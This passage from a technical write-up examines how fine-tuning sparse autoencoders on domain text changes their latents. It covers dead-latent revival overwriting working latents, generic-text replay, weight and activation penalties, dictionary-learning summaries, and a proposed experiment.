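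3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one, and make it the latent's new decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for all the replaced weights.

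The short encoder row makes the new latent fire only weakly at first, which limits the disruption. Resampling still causes sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often makes training diverge.

The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues call AuxK, leaves the weights in place and trains them on a second task. It flags a latent as dead when it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each token, it then selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ flagged latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct the error of the main SAE, $e = x - \hat{x}$. If their combined output is $\hat{e}$, the full loss is

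$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

They typically set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512, or more generally to a power of two near half the activation's dimension, and $\alpha$ to 1/32. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments. With the auxiliary loss and encoder rows initialized parallel to the decoder vectors, only 7% were dead even in their largest SAE, with 16 million latents.

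### How revival can overwrite a healthy latent

Both methods count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire on the training text. In ordinary training, that text is generic, so a latent that never fires on it is useless. In fine-tuning on chemistry, the cricket latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, even though it still works on newspapers. The algorithm then retrains it on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct in chemistry papers, so the latent keeps its index but loses its original meaning.

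With resampling, the change happens in one step, when the cricket latent's decoder vector becomes the scaled activation of a badly reconstructed chemistry token.

The auxiliary loss works more gradually. Let the cricket latent's encoder row and decoder vector both equal the unit direction $c$. Suppose the living latents leave the residual $0.3c + 0.6h$ on some chemistry token, where $h$ is a chemical concept at right angles to $c$. The cricket latent's pre-activation is 0.3, but the weakest latent that TopK keeps has 0.5, so the cricket latent stays silent.

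Once flagged, the latent fires at 0.3 in the auxiliary reconstruction and supplies $0.3c$. The remaining error is $0.6h$, which turns the decoder vector toward $h$. If the other latents don't change, training on this token ends when the latent supplies the whole residual. Its decoder vector is then $0.45c + 0.89h$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with the old vector, and it fires at 0.67. That exceeds 0.5, so the latent now fires in the main SAE too, and the main loss keeps training it as a chemistry latent. Its encoder row may have changed much less, so for a while the latent could still fire on cricket scores, but it would add a chemical concept to their reconstruction.

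The auxiliary loss's small weight of 1/32 offers little protection, because Adam cancels it out for a latent that receives only the auxiliary gradient. Gao and colleagues choose a very small constant in Adam's denominator to keep the optimiser insensitive to the scale of the loss.

With revival switched on, latents specific to generic text are the most at risk of losing their decoder directions, because they never fire on the domain text. This reverses the earlier prediction that they should keep those directions.

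### How likely reuse is

The length of the inactivity window matters a lot. If a latent fires independently on a share $p$ of domain tokens, the chance that it stays silent through a window of $n$ tokens is about $e^{-pn}$:

| Firing frequency on domain text | Window of 0.41 million tokens | 10 million | 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 66% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
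| 1 in 10 million | 96% | 37% | Below 0.1% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest window is 100 steps of 4,096 tokens each. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a window of 100 steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for a Mistral model. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) resamples latents after 1,000 silent steps, using the inputs with the highest loss in the current batch. *SPARC* (2025) reinitialises even latents that still fire if their frequency stays below one in 1,000 for more than 1,000 steps. In domain fine-tuning, that rule would erase many latents that the domain text still regularly activates.

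A short run may end before any latent has been silent long enough to count as dead. With a window of 10 million tokens, the auxiliary loss would not have had time to damage any latents in Muhamed and colleagues' physics run or in the textbook experiment. In a billion-token run, it could act on the cricket latent for 99% of training.

Whether AuxK can change a silent latent also depends on the SAE's activation rule. Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK applies ReLU to the flagged latents, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, a latent that is silent on the domain text has no positive pre-activations there, so this form of the auxiliary loss can't change it. Under TopK or a positive threshold, a silent latent often has small positive pre-activations and can therefore get a gradient from AuxK. Resampling can reinitialize a silent latent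 whatever the sign of its pre-activations.

Some variants of the auxiliary loss remove this protection. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a leaky version that lets a little of each negative value through, and confirms on artificial data that this gives permanently negative latents a gradient. The change helps latents that really are dead, but it would also expose healthy generic latents to the gradient when they are strongly negative on chemistry text. *FineScope* (2025) scales its auxiliary loss with the number of flagged latents, up to a maximum, so a narrow domain that silences many latents would bring the loss to full strength.

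The reuse of healthy latents is an inference from these algorithms, and no published experiment seems to test it. Koriagin and colleagues don't say whether they used a revival method, so it's unclear whether reuse contributed to the forgetting they measured. Their stitching result is weak evidence that it didn't contribute much. Reused latents should have been among those that changed most, and copying the most changed latents back transferred only 7% of the gain on chemistry.

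*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on the embeddings that a search system uses for medical texts. With 64 active latents, adding the auxiliary loss to revive dead latents cut their number from about 2,713 to 38, out of 9,216. Search results stayed about the same on the medical training domain but were worse in three of ten comparisons outside it. This indirectly suggests that reviving latents on domain text can bring little benefit in that domain and some harm elsewhere. The study doesn't show healthy latents being overwritten, because the revived latents had been dead on medical text and had no known use elsewhere.

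A direct test would be to fine-tune the same SAE twice, with and without revival, and compare the latents that fired on generic text but not on the domain text before fine-tuning. If their decoder vectors keep a cosine similarity near 1 with the original vectors without revival, but many fall far below that with revival, then revival has reused those latents.

### Protecting healthy latents

The simplest remedy is to switch revival off during fine-tuning. Dead latents then stay dead, which leaves the SAE less spare capacity for new domain concepts, and more latents may die during the run. Brzozowski and Chung report that their aligned training keeps the share of dead latents near zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. They trained those SAEs from scratch, so it is unclear whether the method also prevents deaths when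 an existing SAE is fine-tuned on a new domain.

Another remedy is to keep revival on but count inactivity on generic text. Replay does this automatically if the counter includes the generic tokens. Without replay, the code can periodically run the current SAE over stored generic activations and update the counters, without training on those activations. This protects every latent that still fires on the stored text from revival, and also detects latents that die during the run. Because the language model is fixed, the activations never need recomputing. Storing them for ten million tokens from a model with 768 dimensions takes about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

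The third option is to revive only latents that were dead before fine-tuning began, which can be identified by running the old SAE once over generic text. This looks like the best default, because it reuses dead latents and leaves working ones alone. How much capacity it frees depends on the SAE. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million latents were alive in the 34-million-latent SAE of Templeton and colleagues, whereas a well-trained small SAE may have almost no dead latents. The generic sample must be large, or latents that fire rarely but still work will be counted as dead. A revived latent can also interfere with generic text if it starts to fire there, so it needs the same checks as any other new latent.

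## Whether replaying generic text prevents drift

Replay means mixing generic text into the domain text during fine-tuning. It is the obvious remedy for forgetting, since the loss then covers tokens on which the SAE needs its old latents. If a share $p$ of the training tokens is generic, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_p = p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{generic}}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + (1 - p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{domain}}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

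plus any sparsity and auxiliary terms. This is an average reconstruction error, and nothing in it refers to what latent 4,012 used to do. If the toy SAE's money and chemistry latents exchange all their weights, $\mathcal{L}_p$ stays the same for every $p$, even $p = 1$. Replay can preserve a latent's meaning only indirectly, when the steps that would change the meaning also make generic reconstruction worse.

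### One latent with a share of generic text

In the earlier example, a single latent with tied, unit-length weights started at the generic input (1, 0) and turned all the way to the domain input (0.8, 0.6). With replay it stops somewhere in between, at an angle $\varphi$ from its old direction that satisfies

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{0.96\,(1 - p)}{p + 0.28\,(1 - p)}$$

| Generic share $p$ | Cosine with old direction | Generic squared error | Domain squared error |
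|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Replaying generic text as 10% of the training tokens hardly reduces drift. The generic tokens pull a latent back toward its original direction only once it has moved away, and when they make up a small share of the data, their pull balances that of the domain tokens only after the latent has drifted far.

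In this example, stopping early can also achieve everything that replay does, because both methods leave the latent somewhere on the same arc between the two inputs. Stopping a run without replay when the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 0.41 gives exactly the latent that 50% replay gives. With many latents the two methods should differ, because stopping early limits every change to the latents, while replay limits only the changes that raise error on generic text. A comparison of replay with no replay should therefore include early-stopped runs.

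Spare latents change the result more than $p$ does. If some setting of the weights makes both errors zero, that setting is best for every $p$ between 0 and 1, and $p$ affects only how fast training reaches it. Without replay, every setting with zero domain error is equally good, however badly it reconstructs generic text. Even with replay, training may not reach the best setting. With TopK, $k = 1$ and the spare latent at (0, 1), the spare latent still never fires, and the errors in the table remain. With an auxiliary loss, it could learn to supply the residual of (−0.1, 0.3) that the first latent leaves on the domain input at $p = 0.5$. Without replay, the first latent eventually leaves no residual on that input for the spare latent to learn from.

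### The share that a single latent experiences

The share $p$ describes the text, but what matters to a latent is the mixture of tokens on which it fires. If it fires on a fraction $g$ of generic tokens and a fraction $h$ of domain tokens, at similar strengths, the generic share of its own training signal is

$$q = \frac{p\,g}{p\,g + (1 - p)\,h}$$

and $q$ takes the place of $p$ in the table. For a latent that fires equally often on both kinds of text, $q = p$. For one that fires 100 times as often on the domain text, 50% replay gives a $q$ of only 1%, and getting $q$ to 50% would take 99% replay. These are the latents that fit the domain best, such as a latent for "bond" when the SAE trains on chemistry, and replay does least for them.

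*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken et al.) reports that some latents rotated when only the text changed, although 99% of the mixture was old text. A low $q$ may explain this. If a latent fires on one old token in 100,000 and one new token in 100, only 9% of its firings come from old text ($q$), even though old text makes up 99% of the mixture ($p$). The paper doesn't report a run that continued on the old mixture, so some of the rotation may have had nothing to do with the new text.

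Replay is also weak against absorption. In the earlier example, mortgages and lending appeared together on 1% of loan-contract tokens, without exceptions, and on 0.01% of web tokens, with one exception for every ten joint tokens. By the same formula, with $\lambda = 0.05$, absorption is complete once joint tokens outnumber exceptions by 40 to 1. With 50% replay, the ratio is still about 1,000 to 1, and absorption would become partial only with more than 97% replay. The formula is only a rough guide, but 1,000 to 1 is far above the threshold. The exceptions are also so rare that getting them wrong would hardly lower generic EV.

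### Rare latents

A latent that fires once per million generic tokens will fire about 100 times in a run of one billion tokens with 10% replay. In a run of 10 million tokens with the same share of replay, it will fire about once, and has a 37% chance of not firing at all. If it doesn't fire on domain text either, its own weights get no direct gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it may need little protection. But replay also gives it almost no protection against changes in the parts of the autoencoder it shares with other latents.

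In the earlier toy example, shifting the decoder bias by (0, 0.6) silenced the documents latent on "bond", where its pre-activation had been 0.5. If the average residual is zero on generic text and (0, 0.6) on domain text, and nothing else moves, replaying a fraction $p$ of generic text reduces the shift to $0.6\,(1 - p)$. With 10% replay, the shift is 0.54 and the latent still stops firing. With 25%, the shift is 0.45 and the latent fires at 0.05. Once the latent is silent on a token, replaying that token gives it no gradient, so replay can reactivate it only by changing the bias or the competing latents.

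Replay also affects which latents an auxiliary loss treats as dead. Suppose a latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired in the last 10 million tokens. The once-per-million latent then has a 37% chance of not firing in a given window at 10% replay, 8% at 25% and 0.7% at 50%. At 50% replay it fires about 500 times in a billion tokens, so about three of the gaps between firings should be longer than the window, and in each of them the auxiliary loss can begin to overwrite the latent. Real firings cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps more common. Counting only generic tokens toward the 10 million would reduce the chance of not firing in a window to 0.005% at any replay share.

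### What mixed training has achieved

Koriagin and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have tested replay while fine-tuning an SAE's own weights on domain text. They fine-tuned on different mixtures of UN debates and generic text, for different numbers of steps, and plotted each run's explained variance on the debates against its explained variance on generic web text. They also plotted a frozen SAE combined with a second SAE trained on its errors. This combination needs no generic text, and it came closer than any fine-tuning run to the corner of the plot where both values are high. The description of the plot doesn't give the proportions of the mixtures, so it is hard to tell how much each increase in replay helped.

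The combination has 1,024 more latents than the fine-tuned SAE, and more latents fire per token on the debates, so part of its advantage could come from extra capacity rather than from freezing the old weights. A fairer comparison would use full fine-tuning with both replay and 1,024 extra latents. The toy example suggests that this could do much better than replay alone.

The plot also shows only explained variance (EV), so we can't tell from it how many of a mixed run's labels are still right. The frozen SAE avoids this uncertainty because its old latents can't change. The new latents don't seem to be any harder to interpret than the old ones. Their explanations had a mean detection score of 0.75 on chemistry text, against 0.67 for a sample of old latents on web text. When Koriagin and colleagues added the second SAEs for all three domains at once, generic EV stayed between 0.712 and 0.715,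 against 0.719 for the original.

Researchers have studied replay much more in language models. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares training on a target domain alone with training on a mixture that is about 25% generic web text, using the same total number of tokens. Averaged over four domains, replay reduced forgetting by about 70% and reduced the gain on the target domain by about 6%. For the toy latent, replay at $p = 0.25$ also reduces the domain gain by about 6%, but it reduces forgetting by only 36%. The difference isn't surprising, because a language model has many more parameters with which to represent the two kinds of text separately. Replay may help a large SAE more than the toy latent but less than a language model. The language model result is indirect evidence about SAEs, because the experiment changed the model's weights and didn't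 involve an SAE.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a network can forget an early task even when training replays all the earlier data. This happens when the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. A latent with a low $q$ faces a similar risk.

One could also adjust the share of replay text during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) does this for language models, based on how far the loss on replay examples has risen above the original model's. The method substantially reduced forgetting, even when the replay text was only a proxy for the original training text. But it can respond only to forgetting that raises the loss on that text. An SAE version that monitored EV on generic text would have the same limitation, and would not respond if two latents exchanged meanings.

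### Holding the weights in place

Other methods limit how much the latents can change. The simplest is to lower the learning rate, which works much like training for fewer steps because every latent moves less, including those whose movement would be harmless. Short runs have only mild effects on latents, which suggests that a lower learning rate would also reduce drift, but the autoencoder would learn less about the domain. No published experiment seems to vary the learning rate alone and then track individual latents.

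Freezing the encoder gives a stronger guarantee. If the encoder rows, biases, thresholds and any vector subtracted from the input are fixed, every latent fires on the same tokens at the same strength as before. Labels that describe when a latent fires stay as accurate, and monitors keep working. The decoder can still drift. If the toy latent keeps its encoder row at (1, 0) and only its unit-length decoder vector can move, that vector turns to (0.8, 0.6), and generic error rises to 0.40, slightly more than when both moved together. This change in direction would break steering. The decoder-only run in *ScopeSAE* used a frozen encoder of this kind, but no published study seems to compare drift under this approach with drift under full fine-tuning.

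A softer method adds a penalty on the distance from the old weights:

$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_i \Big( \lVert w'_i - w_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d'_i - d_i \rVert^2 \Big)$$

where primes mark the new weights. Unlike replay, the penalty treats every latent alike, however rarely it fires on generic text, so it can protect latents with a low $q$. It also makes an exchange of two latents expensive. It has to cover the biases too, or the shared decoder bias could still silence latents. Distance is only a rough guide to function, though. As the section on weights showed, a very small turn of an encoder row toward a large average activation can make a latent fire on most tokens.

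Ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their old values. It can help when training starts from scratch. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits shared 22.5% of their active latents across three random seeds with such a penalty, compared with 1.9% without it. In fine-tuning, though, weight decay would shrink silent latents, as described earlier. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) derive that unused features face the same danger inside a network that learns tasks one after another.

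Another option is a hard limit on how far each decoder vector can turn. The "soft-frozen" decoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept each vector at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and the same code could hold a trained SAE near its old directions. A minimum of 0.8 would be too loose, since the toy latent can reach the domain input without going below it. With a minimum of 0.95, the toy latent would stop with an error of about 0.10 on each input, as it does with 50% replay, but without any generic text. Even a strict limit wouldn't rule out forgetting, because very small turns in 50 latents that fire together can add up to a large error.

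### Matching the old activations

A penalty can also apply to what the latents do. The researcher runs the old SAE once over a sample of generic text, stores its activations $f_i(x)$, and adds

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{generic}} \sum_i \big( f'_i(x) - f_i(x) \big)^2$$

to the loss, where $f'_i$ is the activation of the latent that now has index $i$. If the toy money and chemistry latents exchange their weights, "bond" activates index 3 at 2.0 instead of index 1, which adds 8 to the sum, while the replay loss doesn't change.

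The formula has two gaps. It ignores the decoder, which one can fix by comparing the contributions $f_i(x)\,d_i$ instead. And if a latent has stopped firing on one of its old tokens, the penalty is positive but gives that latent no gradient. Comparing pre-activations avoids this, and it turns out to be cheap. If $\Delta w_i$ and $\Delta b_i$ are the changes in the encoder row and the effective bias, the average squared change in the pre-activation is

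$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generic}}\big[ (\Delta w_i \cdot x + \Delta b_i)^2 \big]$$

This penalty depends on the generic text only through the averages of $x$ and of the products of its entries. For activations with 768 dimensions, these fit in one matrix with 769 rows and columns. The penalty rises sharply when the weights turn toward the average activation, whereas plain weight distance treats that turn like any other change of the same size. But because the penalty is averaged over all generic tokens, a change that affects only the few tokens on which a rare latent fires barely raises it. Protecting rare latents therefore requires a sample that includes tokens on which they fire. Collecting 100 examples for a latent that fires once per million tokens takes one pass over about 100 million tokens, and training can then reuse those examples.

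All the evidence on this kind of matching comes from cases where the model changed. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) holds a language model's old predictions fixed on replay text during fine-tuning. This led to the least forgetting, though ordinary replay did almost as well. The replay text can also come from the model itself. When a very small transformer learned four simple number tasks one after another, replaying examples it had generated eliminated forgetting. This could help people who download an SAE without its original training text, since they could sample generic text from the language model the SAE was trained on.

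Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, test a penalty on latent activations directly, but use it to protect an image classifier. After each group of image classes, they train an SAE on the classifier's activations for 500 stored images and freeze it. While the classifier learns the next group, the penalty keeps the SAE's latent activations on the stored images close to their old values. The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were as follows:

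| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Matching latents from the latest stored set | 32% | 73 |
| Matching latents from all stored sets | 57% | 46 |
| Latest stored set, with replay | 71% | 26 |
| All stored sets, with replay | 78% | 20 |

Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy, in percentage points. Matching worked much better when combined with replay, which Faber and colleagues attribute to the training signal that replay gives the classifier itself. Keeping the older stored sets also helped, because the activations in the latest set have already drifted. When an SAE is fine-tuned on chemistry and later on law, this suggests matching it to the original SAE as well as the chemistry version.

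*From Weights to Features* (2026) applies a similar penalty to language models, using a small number of stored training sequences from earlier tasks. This penalty also protects the model while the SAE stays fixed. If the SAE were being trained, the penalty would act on its encoder rather than on the activations it receives. There seems to be no published test of this.

### Stored statistics from dictionary learning

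Before SAEs, researchers learned dictionaries of directions with algorithms that keep a compact summary of past data. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, process one input $x_t$ at a time. There is no encoder. The algorithm computes the activations $\alpha_t$ that reconstruct $x_t$ best under an L1 penalty, given the current dictionary $D$, and adds the result to two matrices:

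$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \alpha_t \alpha_t^{\top}, \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + x_t \alpha_t^{\top}$$

It then chooses the dictionary, with columns of length at most one, that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}(D^{\top} D A_t) - \text{Tr}(D^{\top} B_t)$$

Apart from terms that don't depend on $D$, this is half the summed squared error on all inputs so far, with each input keeping the activations it had when it arrived. If such an algorithm trains on generic text and then on chemistry text, the generic text keeps its full weight, even though the algorithm doesn't store any of it.

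This differs from replay because it uses the old activations. Replay encodes each generic token again with the current SAE, so another latent can take over the token without penalty. $A$ and $B$ keep each token tied to the latents that originally fired on it. Swapping two columns of $D$ would therefore raise the error, so the summary protects each column's identity as well as the reconstruction.

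The summary protects a latent more strongly the more often that latent has fired on generic text. Suppose the toy latent has fired 1,000 times at strength 1 on the generic input, and then fires 1,000 times at 0.8 on the domain input. The update turns it to about (0.96, 0.28). If it had fired only ten times on generic text, it would end up at about (0.80, 0.59), almost at the domain input. Like replay, the summary doesn't protect latents that fire much more often on domain text than on generic text.

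Mairal and colleagues describe two adjustments that would be useful here, although they intended them for other purposes. The first reduces the weight of old data by multiplying the contribution of input $i$ out of $t$ by $(i/t)^{\rho}$. If the first half of the data is generic, it gets 50% of the total weight for $\rho = 0$, 25% for $\rho = 1$ and 6% for $\rho = 3$. The second starts the algorithm from $A_0 = t_0 I$ and $B_0 = t_0 D_0$, which keeps the dictionary near its initial value $D_0$. This is the penalty on distance from old weights, with $\mu = t_0$. It treats every latent as if it had already fired $t_0$ times at strength 1 on its own decoder vector, so rare latents get the same protection as common ones.

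*Neurogenesis-Inspired Dictionary Learning* (Garg, Rish and colleagues, 2017) added a change of domain, which the original experiments lacked. Dictionaries were trained on word statistics from biology texts and then mathematics texts, with 2,750 samples of each. One dictionary had a fixed size, and the other added random new columns whenever its reconstruction was poor and removed columns it hardly used. After this training, both reconstructed biology equally well, but the fixed-size dictionary was clearly worse on mathematics.

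Garg and colleagues prove why this happens in an extreme case. If each column has only a few non-zero entries, and the two domains share no non-zero dimensions, the old columns all have zero activation on the new data. $A$ and $B$ then stay as they were, and the dictionary never learns the new domain. A spare latent that never fires fails to learn for the same reason. A typical SAE is far from this case because its decoder vectors have non-zero entries almost everywhere. When Garg and colleagues used dense columns on images, adding new columns made practically no difference to reconstruction or classification. They didn't measure whether each column kept its meaning.

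For an SAE, the method works well with a frozen encoder, because latent activations on generic text then never change, and $A$ and $B$ give the exact generic reconstruction error for any decoder. (The decoder bias counts as one more latent whose activation is always 1.) Training with this error has the same effect as replaying the entire generic sample at every step, without processing any generic tokens. The matrix $A$ has one row and one column per latent. At four bytes per entry, it takes about 1 gigabyte for 16,384 latents and 69 gigabytes for 131,072, although most entries should be close to zero. This combination also appears to be untested.

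### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment needs a public SAE whose original training text is available, and a language model that stays fixed. Copies of the SAE would each train on one billion chemistry tokens, plus enough generic text to make up 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the total. The number of chemistry tokens is held constant so that a larger share of replay doesn't reduce the training on chemistry. One more copy would train only on generic text, as a control. The auxiliary loss should be off in all runs.

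For each run, the researcher would refit the threshold on generic text, measure generic EV at an L0 of 50, and track each latent's decoder cosine, its activation overlap on held-out generic text, and how well its old explanation still fits. They would then compare each replay run with a saved checkpoint from the run without replay, stopped early enough to have the same EV on chemistry. If the replay run has higher activation overlap, replay preserves the latents' meanings better than stopping early does. If it has higher generic EV but no higher overlap, replay has an advantage over stopping early only in reconstruction.

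Latents should also be grouped by how much more often they fired on chemistry than on generic text before fine-tuning. If $q$ is the right measure, drift at a given replay share should increase steadily across these groups, and 50% replay should do little to reduce drift in latents that fired 100 times as often on chemistry. Repeating the 25% replay run once with 1,024 spare latents, once with a frozen encoder, and once with a penalty on changes in pre-activations would show whether any of these changes protects the latents that replay can't protect.
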